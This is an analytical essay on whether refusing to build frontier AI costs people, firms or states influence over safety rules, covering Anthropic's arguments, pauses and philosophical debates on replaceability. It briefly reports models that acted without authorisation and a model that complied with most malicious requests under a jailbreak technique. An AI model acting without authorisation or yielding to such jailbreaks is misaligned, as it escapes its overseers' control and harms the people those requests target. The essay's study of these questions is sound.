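# Does Refusing to Build Frontier AI Cost an Actor Its Say Over Safety Rules?

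## What counts as abstaining, and what counts as influence

A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some people, firms and governments that could join in this work, or try to, decline because they think it is too dangerous. They may give up the chance to shape safety rules if those rules come from the companies that build the technology, but staying away may do little to reduce their influence, or may even increase it, if the rules come from elsewhere.

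Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic (the maker of Claude), resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the AI industry, as The Next Web reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but he stayed at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, summarises the reasoning Coxon rejected, which was that no rival would act as responsibly as Anthropic, so Anthropic had the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. That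 is partly a claim about influence, and it is hard to test until its terms are defined.

### Frontier AI and safety norms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines it by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). That definition sets no fixed threshold of computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does, and it also includes the leading specialised systems. Because a statute needs a more definite boundary, California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

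What counts as abstaining depends on where the frontier is, and the frontier moves. A company that trains modest models for hospitals abstains from frontier AI even though it builds AI. A company that stops training larger models remains at the frontier for a while, then falls behind without making any further decision. A refusal has to be renewed with each generation of models, since last year's frontier system may now be available for anyone to download.

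A safety norm is a rule or shared expectation about how people build and use a dangerous technology. It can be a voluntary practice, a law or a treaty obligation, and a voluntary practice can become law. Since 2023, several frontier developers have voluntarily published documents describing how they plan to test for and control serious dangers from their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. Senate Bill 53 then required large developers to publish one, and the legislature noted in its findings that the major companies had already established the practice themselves. By that account, developers devised the norm and a legislature that builds no AI made it binding, so both set the rule.

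### Four kinds of non-builder

Principled abstention means declining, for moral or safety reasons, to build something one could build or help to build. Most actors that don't build frontier AI lack the ability to do either, so they are not abstaining in this sense.

Almost all states are in that position. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control roughly nine tenths of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI, and developers in those countries made all fifty of the highest-ranked models. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial institutions and industry but no frontier developer, are among those that cannot build, at least for now.

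Refusers have the means to help build frontier AI but decline to use them. Examples include a machine-learning researcher who turns down a job at OpenAI on safety grounds, and a company that has the chips and staff to train a frontier model but, for the same reason, uses them for other work. Among states, nuclear history offers clearer candidates than AI does, since several countries had the industry and engineers to build a bomb but never did, though their motives were mixed. Inability can also be hard to tell from refusal. A government that could never have paid for a frontier laboratory may present its lack of one as restraint, and it loses nothing by doing so.

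People and companies that built frontier AI and then stopped or left are a different case, because they keep what they learned. Coxon left with three years' knowledge of how two companies train their models, and he could not take back the work he had done there. A brief pause does not put a company in this group. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026 to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But OpenAI also told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

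Some actors would stop building only if others did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules on every company. In July 2026 a large group of employees at frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development; Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,100, and Nolan above 1,300. The companies meanwhile go "full speed ahead", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) puts it, while all but begging for regulation or a global pause. The law is part of what holds them back. Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Conditional abstention is hard to assess because the abstainer is still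 a builder until the others stop, and outsiders have no easy way to tell whether its offer is sincere.

The record of states that cannot build frontier AI is weak evidence about actors that refuse to build it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations count of a hundred states that were party to none of the seven most important international AI initiatives. Even if those states also have almost no say over safety rules, the reason could be that many of them lack large markets, technical ministries or diplomatic weight, all of which a refuser may have. A refuser can also change its mind, which gives builders and governments a reason to attend to its conditions. And by giving up money or power, it shows that it takes the danger seriously, which a state without chips does not show by failing to train a model.

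The inference also fails in the other direction. If the European Union wins concessions from AI companies because they want to sell to Europeans, a researcher thinking of resigning can't conclude anything about her own chances of influencing them, because she doesn't control access to a market.

### How an actor gets a say

Influence over safety norms runs through at least six channels, and building is an advantage in only some of them.

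A developer can influence its rivals by example. If it adopts a safeguard and its business survives, rivals can no longer use the excuse that the safeguard is unworkable, and their staff, customers and regulators can ask why they have not copied it. Refusing to build can also set an example, but probably only for people who see the refuser as being in their own position.

Technical knowledge matters earlier, while a rule is still being drafted. Its drafters need to know what a test can detect, what a safeguard costs and which failures have already happened, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Builders have a clear advantage here, though law can reduce it. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send California's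 Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

Access to decision-makers means reaching them before they decide. It ranges from a few minutes as a guest at a consultation to a director's vote. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gained the stronger kind when he joined the company's board and safety committee on 9 September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

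An actor that controls something builders need can influence them by threatening to withhold it. Chips are the standard case, and Chesterman cites US export controls on advanced semiconductors as proof that Washington can constrain who gets the computing power for frontier systems. Cloud services, electricity and skilled labour could be used the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) urges middle powers to ask where in the AI economy they could occupy a valuable bottleneck, although it focuses more on their prosperity than on safety rules. How much influence an actor gains this way depends on whether builders can find a substitute. The sole supplier of a component can attach conditions to it, while a researcher who quits may be replaced within a month. This is usually called replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work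 if a given actor refused.

Legal authority lets an actor compel others, which none of the other channels does directly. In June 2026 the White House invoked national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, The Next Web reported. A state that hosts no frontier developer cannot regulate a model as it is being created, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes, but it may still have some control over how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate about it. International bodies usually have weaker authority. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states made their own commitments on digital law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

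The last channel is public credibility, or how readily people believe a warning or a reassurance. Expertise raises it and an obvious interest lowers it, so being a builder can help or hurt. Some readers took Hubinger's estimate for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Coxon could answer that suspicion by pointing out that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, as reported in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

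### Measuring influence, and what it leaves out

Counterfactual influence is the difference an actor makes to the rules, compared with what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. Let R(build) stand for the rules that emerge if the actor builds and R(refuse) for the rules that emerge if it refuses, and suppose that some scale scores both by how far they go in the direction the actor wants. The influence that refusal costs is then

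R(build) − R(refuse).

A positive result means the actor lost some of its say by refusing, zero means refusing made no difference, and a negative result means the actor gained a say by staying out. Only one of the two terms can be observed, so the other has to be estimated from comparison with similar actors, the testimony of people who took the decisions, or judgement. A state that could never have built frontier AI never had the option that R(build) describes, which is another reason its record cannot show how much say an actor loses by refusing.

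The answer also depends on what "refuse" means, since people who refuse go on to do different things. Coxon left the industry, while Benton went to an evaluator. The size of the actor matters too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains his move from a grant-making foundation to the company partly by imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic. The landscape without it seems worse to him, though he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does net good. He then considers his own job separately, because one person can do good inside an institution that does harm. Likewise, proof that Anthropic had shaped a law would not show that any particular researcher there had influenced it.

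Visibility, seats at meetings and signatures are much easier to count than counterfactual influence, but they are poor substitutes for it. Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios. The next day, Forlini (2026) put the figure at over 150 million and complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. The Pentagon rejected the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders was convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers, but he has proposed a ban on superintelligence and might well have held the briefing anyway.

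Counting memberships measures influence no better. In 2024 the G7 members were the only states party to all seven of those major AI initiatives, so this measure would rank Italy above China in influence over frontier AI. Signatures show who accepted a text, but not who shaped it. By December 2025 the signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with little-known firms such as Lawise and Open Hippo. The list of signatories doesn't distinguish a company that fought for a clause from one that gave way on it or one that was already doing what it required.

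Even a perfect measure of an actor's influence would not show whether the world had become safer. An actor can use its say badly, or for something that turns out not to help. When a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked in 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Had Congress enacted it, few people would have doubted the company's influence, but they would still have disputed whether the law improved safety. The harm an actor does to gain influence can also outweigh the good it does with it. Carlsmith counts faster timelines and a sharper race among the harms of Anthropic's presence at the frontier, and concludes that the good it can do there outweighs them. Someone who weighed the race more heavily could accept everything he says about the company's influence and still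 want it to stop building frontier AI. An actor that refuses to build it might change no rules and still lower the danger slightly, provided that nobody equally able takes its place.

There are three competing answers to the main question. The first is that builders set the rules, because they know what the systems can do and lawmakers tend to start from existing industry practice. The second is that refusers keep or even gain influence, because people trust a warning more when the person giving it has nothing to sell, and because a refusal by someone capable of building can change what others will accept. The third is that building is mostly irrelevant, because an actor with a large market, a scarce input, legal powers or trusted expertise can shape the rules whether or not it trains a model.

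## The case that safety-minded developers must be at the frontier

Anthropic has argued at greater length than its rivals that builders set the rules, partly because it has more to explain: it thinks AI could be catastrophic and builds it anyway. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to train its models' character, call this "a calculated bet" that taking part and trying to shape the technology is better than abstaining. Across the company's statements, the reasoning runs as follows:

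1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular cautious developer works on it.
2. The people who build it largely determine how dangerous it is, and they influence the rules other builders follow.
3. A cautious builder behaves better than the one it displaces.
4. So cautious developers should build, and should do so at the frontier.

Anthropic is not always equally confident that powerful AI is coming anyway. Askell and colleagues say that *if* it is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. In the same month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

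In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He wants to displace builders who are less focused on safety and, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds, authoritarian powers. He concludes that a company that takes this care could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. Much of that claim depends on the company's influence over everyone else.

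### What building is supposed to provide

The best-known mechanism is the race to the top, the hope that one developer's safety practices will push its competitors to match them. Amodei says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

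This is testimony from an interested party, and Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. His commitment on 12 September 2026 is easier to check. He said Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company's systems and processes. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same within hours. Only a company with frontier models could have been the first to make this commitment, although anyone could have proposed the idea. But Altman may have been ready to make the promise anyway, and a promise on social media doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted the practice. Dubach similarly suggests in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain rivals' published safety frameworks just as well as Anthropic's example could.

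Anthropic's argument from research is older. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying safety on frontier models:

- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
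- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

Amodei has since used a version of this argument against the calls for a pause in 2023. He writes that slowing down to work on the alignment of such limited models felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the analogy also weakens the original case for building, because if researchers could learn so little about alignment from the models of 2023, being at the frontier then did less for a company's safety research.

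The four reasons also show only that researchers need access to the strongest models, and working for a company that builds them is one way to get it. In the discussion of *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an outsider's account based partly on conversations with staff, a reader asked why the company had to be a "top player" when it could simply work with large models. The main reason given was that each generation costs more to train and run and philanthropy could not cover the expense, so Anthropic needed investors and revenue. It also wanted the standing in policy debates that comes with being a major developer. Outsiders could also get access to the models as embedded evaluators, but only where a developer agrees to let them in or a law requires it.

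Builders also hold evidence that regulators want. In 2023 Anthropic said that if AI safety proved unsolvable, its job would be to show this and raise the alarm so that institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Its published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to what its models can do, had a related purpose. When a model crossed a danger threshold, Anthropic would use what it had learned to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) concedes that this mostly failed because test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders. Builders may also have reasons to avoid finding danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company acknowledged that its earlier policy had discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

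Askell and colleagues say commercial success gives Anthropic more impact on policy and industry norms, and it has brought the company access to decision-makers. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Amodei attended President Trump's summit for AI executives and had a private dinner with Trump beforehand, where the two reportedly discussed regulation. But access does not guarantee agreement, and Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal to slow AI development within two days of its publication, although Altman and Elon Musk had both endorsed it. Prominence also carries risks. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its political activity could provoke a backlash, and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less transparent competitors.

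Attention also doesn't guarantee that a company will ask for the strictest rules. Lansing points out that Anthropic publicly opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the far weaker Senate Bill 53. Amodei answers that the company argued for a stronger version of Senate Bill 53 than the one that passed.

### Why at the frontier, and not behind it

A company could do much of this from some distance behind the leader, without pushing the technology forward. Amodei addressed that possibility in October 2026, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin was unhappy with Anthropic's response to the backlash over its leaked draft bill. Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's reply and lists Calvin's nine complaints, which include an in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy use of computing power to speed up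 AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answered on X on 21 October. He wrote that much of what Calvin objected to followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years. He said he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind the race to the top were "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He then listed nine of his own decisions that had lost the company money or position and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of these decisions, in which Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

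The Mythos delay is a good example of something only a leader can do, because a company with no lead over its rivals has little to withhold. But most of the list is evidence that Anthropic is cautious. It does not show that competitors followed, let alone that they would have ignored the same conduct from a company a year behind. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions involved sacrifice but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

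The reply also lets a cautious company justify a very wide range of actions. If a company gains influence as it gets closer to the frontier, then buying chips and automating AI research count as contributions to safety, and it becomes hard to say which commercial decisions the strategy would rule out. Amodei acknowledges the drawback in his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

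It therefore matters how quickly influence declines behind the leader. The remark about second place suggests that it drops sharply, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that episode better. In a footnote to the November essay, he describes a more gradual decline, in which the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. Anthropic's favourite example of success fits this view. It credits its first RSP, of September 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market. On the basis of that history, a company could decide to stay a generation behind, giving up some influence in order to add less to the race. The example gives less support to a company that builds nothing, because Anthropic was still a serious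 competitor.

### Why a lone pause might backfire

Anthropic used a related argument when it revised the RSP in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It wrote that if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that the developer that stopped would soon be working on outdated models and lose its ability to do useful safety research, and that the world could end up less safe than if it had carried on. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

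GovAI identifies this as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every frontier developer does, but a company that slows down alone bears the commercial cost. That difficulty is real, but the argument is a forecast, and Anthropic said that the situation it described had not yet arisen. The argument also treats the speed of the other developers as fixed. If being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei says, then a leader that pauses should remove some of the pressure on its rivals. They might then be more careful, or they might take the lead, but the passage in the policy covers only the second outcome.

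Anthropic has since tried a short pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors did not punish this pause, but one morning's trading is a poor guide to how they would treat a year-long one. In the same announcement, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, which gives a rough idea of how much delay it thinks it can accept when acting alone.

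Even that requires a lead, and critics doubt that the lead will last. One objection in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* is that racing to automate AI research makes sense only for a company that expects to get ahead of more dangerous developers. Such a company is unlikely to get far ahead when so much of the world is racing in the same direction.

### The version for states

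Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which presents two scenarios for that year, applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its development and use, and that democracies therefore have to lead.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, the United States has stopped chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. It has also disrupted what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which developers collect a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to write rules before China has comparable systems. Other countries join the democracies because they want the better technology, and Washington has more leverage in negotiations with Beijing over AI governance.

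In the other version, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that in such a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would avoid regulating for fear of losing.

The paper's evidence is strongest on the current difference in caution between American and Chinese developers. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures are a reason to prefer American developers to Chinese ones, but they are not evidence that a country with better models gets to write rules that others obey.

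In Anthropic's unwelcome scenario, China gains influence with second-tier models because they are cheap and run in Chinese-built data centres across poorer countries. The most capable models are still American, so this is a counterexample to the claim that an actor must be at the frontier to have a say. China's say comes from market share. Anthropic acknowledges that leading in intelligence is not sufficient without adoption at home and distribution abroad.

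Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a lead must cover and how long it must last, how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

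The argument for states is also in tension with the one for companies. Anthropic expects close competition between American and Chinese developers to weaken safety, yet it expects competition among companies to improve it. Both could be true, since companies may compete to improve the practices that recruits and customers can see while also cutting the time they spend testing. But then a cautious company that joins the frontier adds to both pressures, and Anthropic's own reasoning about China suggests that crowding the frontier does some harm to safety. And one company's refusal to build frontier AI would threaten an American lead only if that company supplied much of it.

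### Testing the premises

The argument rests on three empirical claims: powerful AI is coming anyway, the developers who build it shape it, and cautious developers behave better. Concluding that cautious developers should build it also requires judging that the benefits of their involvement outweigh the harm from speeding up AI development.

Powerful AI is very likely "coming anyway" if almost any single developer stays out, but it is much less certain to arrive just as soon if every cautious developer does. Suppose that five cautious companies each calculate that their own refusal would delay powerful AI by a month. Each concludes that refusing is pointless, and all five build. Had they all refused, the delay might have been years, because the field would have lost much of its talent and money. Each company was right that AI would come without it, but their decisions to build helped make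 that true, so the argument becomes circular when the whole group relies on it.

By Anthropic's own account, several of its founders developed the scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic says that many of its people have expected very rapid progress ever since that discovery. They were right, but they also helped bring that progress about. Anthropic also says Chinese developers are close behind American ones largely because they use American chips and copy American models. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would probably slow Chinese developers too, though nobody knows by how much.

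In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the premise of this case, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

Defenders have two good replies. First, some developers will build frontier AI no matter what cautious ones do, so the forecast that it is "coming anyway" does not rest only on cautious people's expectations of each other. China has talented laboratories and a government determined to lead, and it could continue whatever Anthropic did. This supports some building by democracies, but it leaves open how many companies must take part and how fast they must go. Second, a builder can try to change the bad situation that the forecast describes. Amodei's September plan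 begins with a step Anthropic takes alone, moves on to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Askell and colleagues admit that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The second reply is only as good as the company's effort to change the situation, since the company is making the race faster in the meantime.

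The claim that a cautious builder behaves better than the one it displaces also assumes that it displaces one. It may not, because the frontier has no fixed number of places. Staff who explained Anthropic's strategy in its early years suggested that the company might draw investors and customers away from OpenAI, which they thought was already going as fast as it could. But OpenAI is still at the frontier. If Anthropic joined without displacing anyone, the right comparison is between the frontier with it and without it, and its good conduct has to make up for whatever speed it adds. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them think it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

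This case assumes that careful development is enough to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, and hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody can make very powerful AI safe, a careful builder's better habits only change who causes the disaster. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but it is difficult to know when to reach that conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic warned that the most dangerous situations might look like the safest ones until very powerful systems already existed. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic complained that a pause had always ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, not on a written threshold.

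## The case for refusing to build

People who refuse to work on a dangerous technology can argue that refusing is right even if they lose influence, or that they lose little or no influence by refusing. Critics of AI companies often make both arguments at once, although each could be true without the other. Building something monstrous could be wrong even if nobody listened to the people who refused, and even if refusers had great influence, that alone would not give anyone a duty to refuse.

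### George and the weapons laboratory

Much of the philosophical debate about refusing goes back to an example in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on the family that is harming them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man is not keen on it either, but he replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

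This is close to Anthropic's argument for building AI, reduced to one person and one job. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce overall, has to say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubted that George should, but he was mainly objecting to the reasoning, as a companion example shows. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, and offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objected to treating who does the killing as irrelevant. In his view, people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and they lose their integrity if they must drop their deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which action would produce the most well-being.

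Williams's example assumes that George is replaceable. If he refuses the job, someone worse will take it, and work on chemical weapons will probably progress faster. Williams also considers whether George's refusal might influence other chemists, but finds this implausible because the decision is not public enough and the others have probably made up their minds. The case can therefore support a right to refuse, but it gives no reason to think that refusing changes anyone else's behaviour.

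The same dispute has played out over Anthropic on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk debate. One critic compared racing to build dangerous AI to murder, which is wrong even if it would prevent more deaths. A defender answered that he would not generally want a country to give up its nuclear weapons alone. He later added that a person you decline to kill stays alive, whereas another company may build the dangerous AI anyway. The critic replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed, and that a general who calls war inevitable never has to take responsibility for starting one. This reply is fair when aimed at the head of a large AI company, whose decisions help make the forecast of an inevitable race come true. It has less force against a junior engineer, who has almost no control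 over the race.

### "Someone else will do it"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) asked whether a person who cares only about consequences has any answer to the older chemist. Glover was broadly a consequentialist, holding that an action's results decide whether it is right. He pointed out that if "someone else will do it" is a good excuse, it excuses almost anything, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

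He did not think that asking "what if everyone did that?" solved the problem. An accurate description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and with that included, the question leads to the older chemist's answer. Leaving out such facts can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off that ignored how its rivals would react might decide to disarm and be destroyed.

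Glover had a better answer to people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover inferred that when a harm builds up by degrees, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. If a thousand engineers of equal importance together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year, each is responsible for about nine hours, which is a long time if the whole world bears the risk. But the principle doesn't support refusing if a replacement would have contributed the same nine hours.

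Glover addressed that problem by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for something more useful to do, which the other candidate might not have done if he had been turned down. Accepting the job would make the research more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while refusing on principle does a little to discredit it. A candidate who failed to get the job would only complain about the shortage of posts. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job intending to do it slowly, he would have to deceive his employer constantly, and Glover thought the dishonesty would be hard to keep out of the rest of his life.

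Some of these side effects are forms of influence, so for a consequentialist the moral argument depends partly on whether refusers have influence. Glover saw that they often don't, writing that it might matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks, but that most people attract far less interest. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. One refusal can also lead to others, in what Glover called a spiral, as when people lose confidence in a currency because others are selling it. But he warned that people usually can't predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

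Glover was also wary of people who refuse mainly to keep themselves blameless, because others may suffer as a result. The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover admired him but distrusted this principle. Even so, he thought Solzhenitsyn's defiance had done good in Russia that nobody could calculate. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence help to create "a climate where social pressures are less".

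### The consequentialist reply

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues more strongly for taking controversial jobs. He measures a worker's impact, whether good or harmful, by comparing what she does with what her replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her impact is one life a week.

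MacAskill grants that George has a reason of integrity to refuse, but thinks that many people are not in his position. Someone may oppose oil companies only because she cares about the climate. If she could work for one without adding to its emissions, and give away much of her salary, she would be mistaken to object to the job. MacAskill points to Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx, and thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, and saved 1,200 Jews. By the same reasoning, if George opposes chemical weapons because they kill people, he might serve that commitment best by taking the job and working slowly.

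Few AI companies would keep an engineer who deliberately produced almost nothing usable, as Oskar Schindler's munitions factory did. Companies hire the candidate they expect to do the job best, so a conscientious employee who works hard may do more harm than her replacement would have.

80,000 Hours itself took a more cautious view of replaceability in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It explained that if an employer's first choice refuses a job, the post may stay empty or go to someone much less able. If the first choice accepts, the runner-up is free to work elsewhere. In AI, that could mean a rival laboratory, in which case accepting the job enlarges the field. Even someone who is half replaceable still adds a great deal of harm if the job is harmful enough. The charity apologised for having presented the idea too simply, and admitted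 that it had used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog argues that everyone who worked in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm the industry caused. MacAskill could answer that each trader was replaceable, but that answer is hard to apply to all of them at once.

### How refusing might preserve influence

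People who refuse to build have no financial stake that listeners need to discount. Karpf thinks nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because people who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership and people who don't will see salesmanship. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. A stake can also affect the judgement of the person who holds it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in debates about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared it would bias what he thought and said about the company. However, an outsider without a stake may also lack the expertise to tell a legislator much about how the models behave.

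Refusal can also be a costly signal, an action that is persuasive because few people would make the sacrifice unless they were sincere. Coxon's resignation two months before his equity vested is an example. One of Anthropic's critics on LessWrong argued that the signal would be far stronger if the company itself shut down for fear of causing human extinction. Hardly any firm has ever closed a multibillion-dollar business on ethical grounds, and he expected such a shutdown to make employees of other AI companies, and their friends, take the danger much more seriously. His opponent thought the other companies would carry on. No frontier developer has tried it, so neither prediction has been tested.

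A costly signal shows only that the refuser is sincere, not that the refusal is right. It also works only if people notice it. A student who never applies to OpenAI may give up as much money as a famous employee who resigns, but the press won't cover her decision. One machine-learning specialist wrote in 2025 that he had decided roughly ten years earlier not to work on making AI more capable, and that he could not tell how much difference this had made. He had thought of several good ideas years before others did. Had he done that work, he might have carried them out badly, or he might have sped OpenAI up by 2 percent just by asking good questions at lunch.

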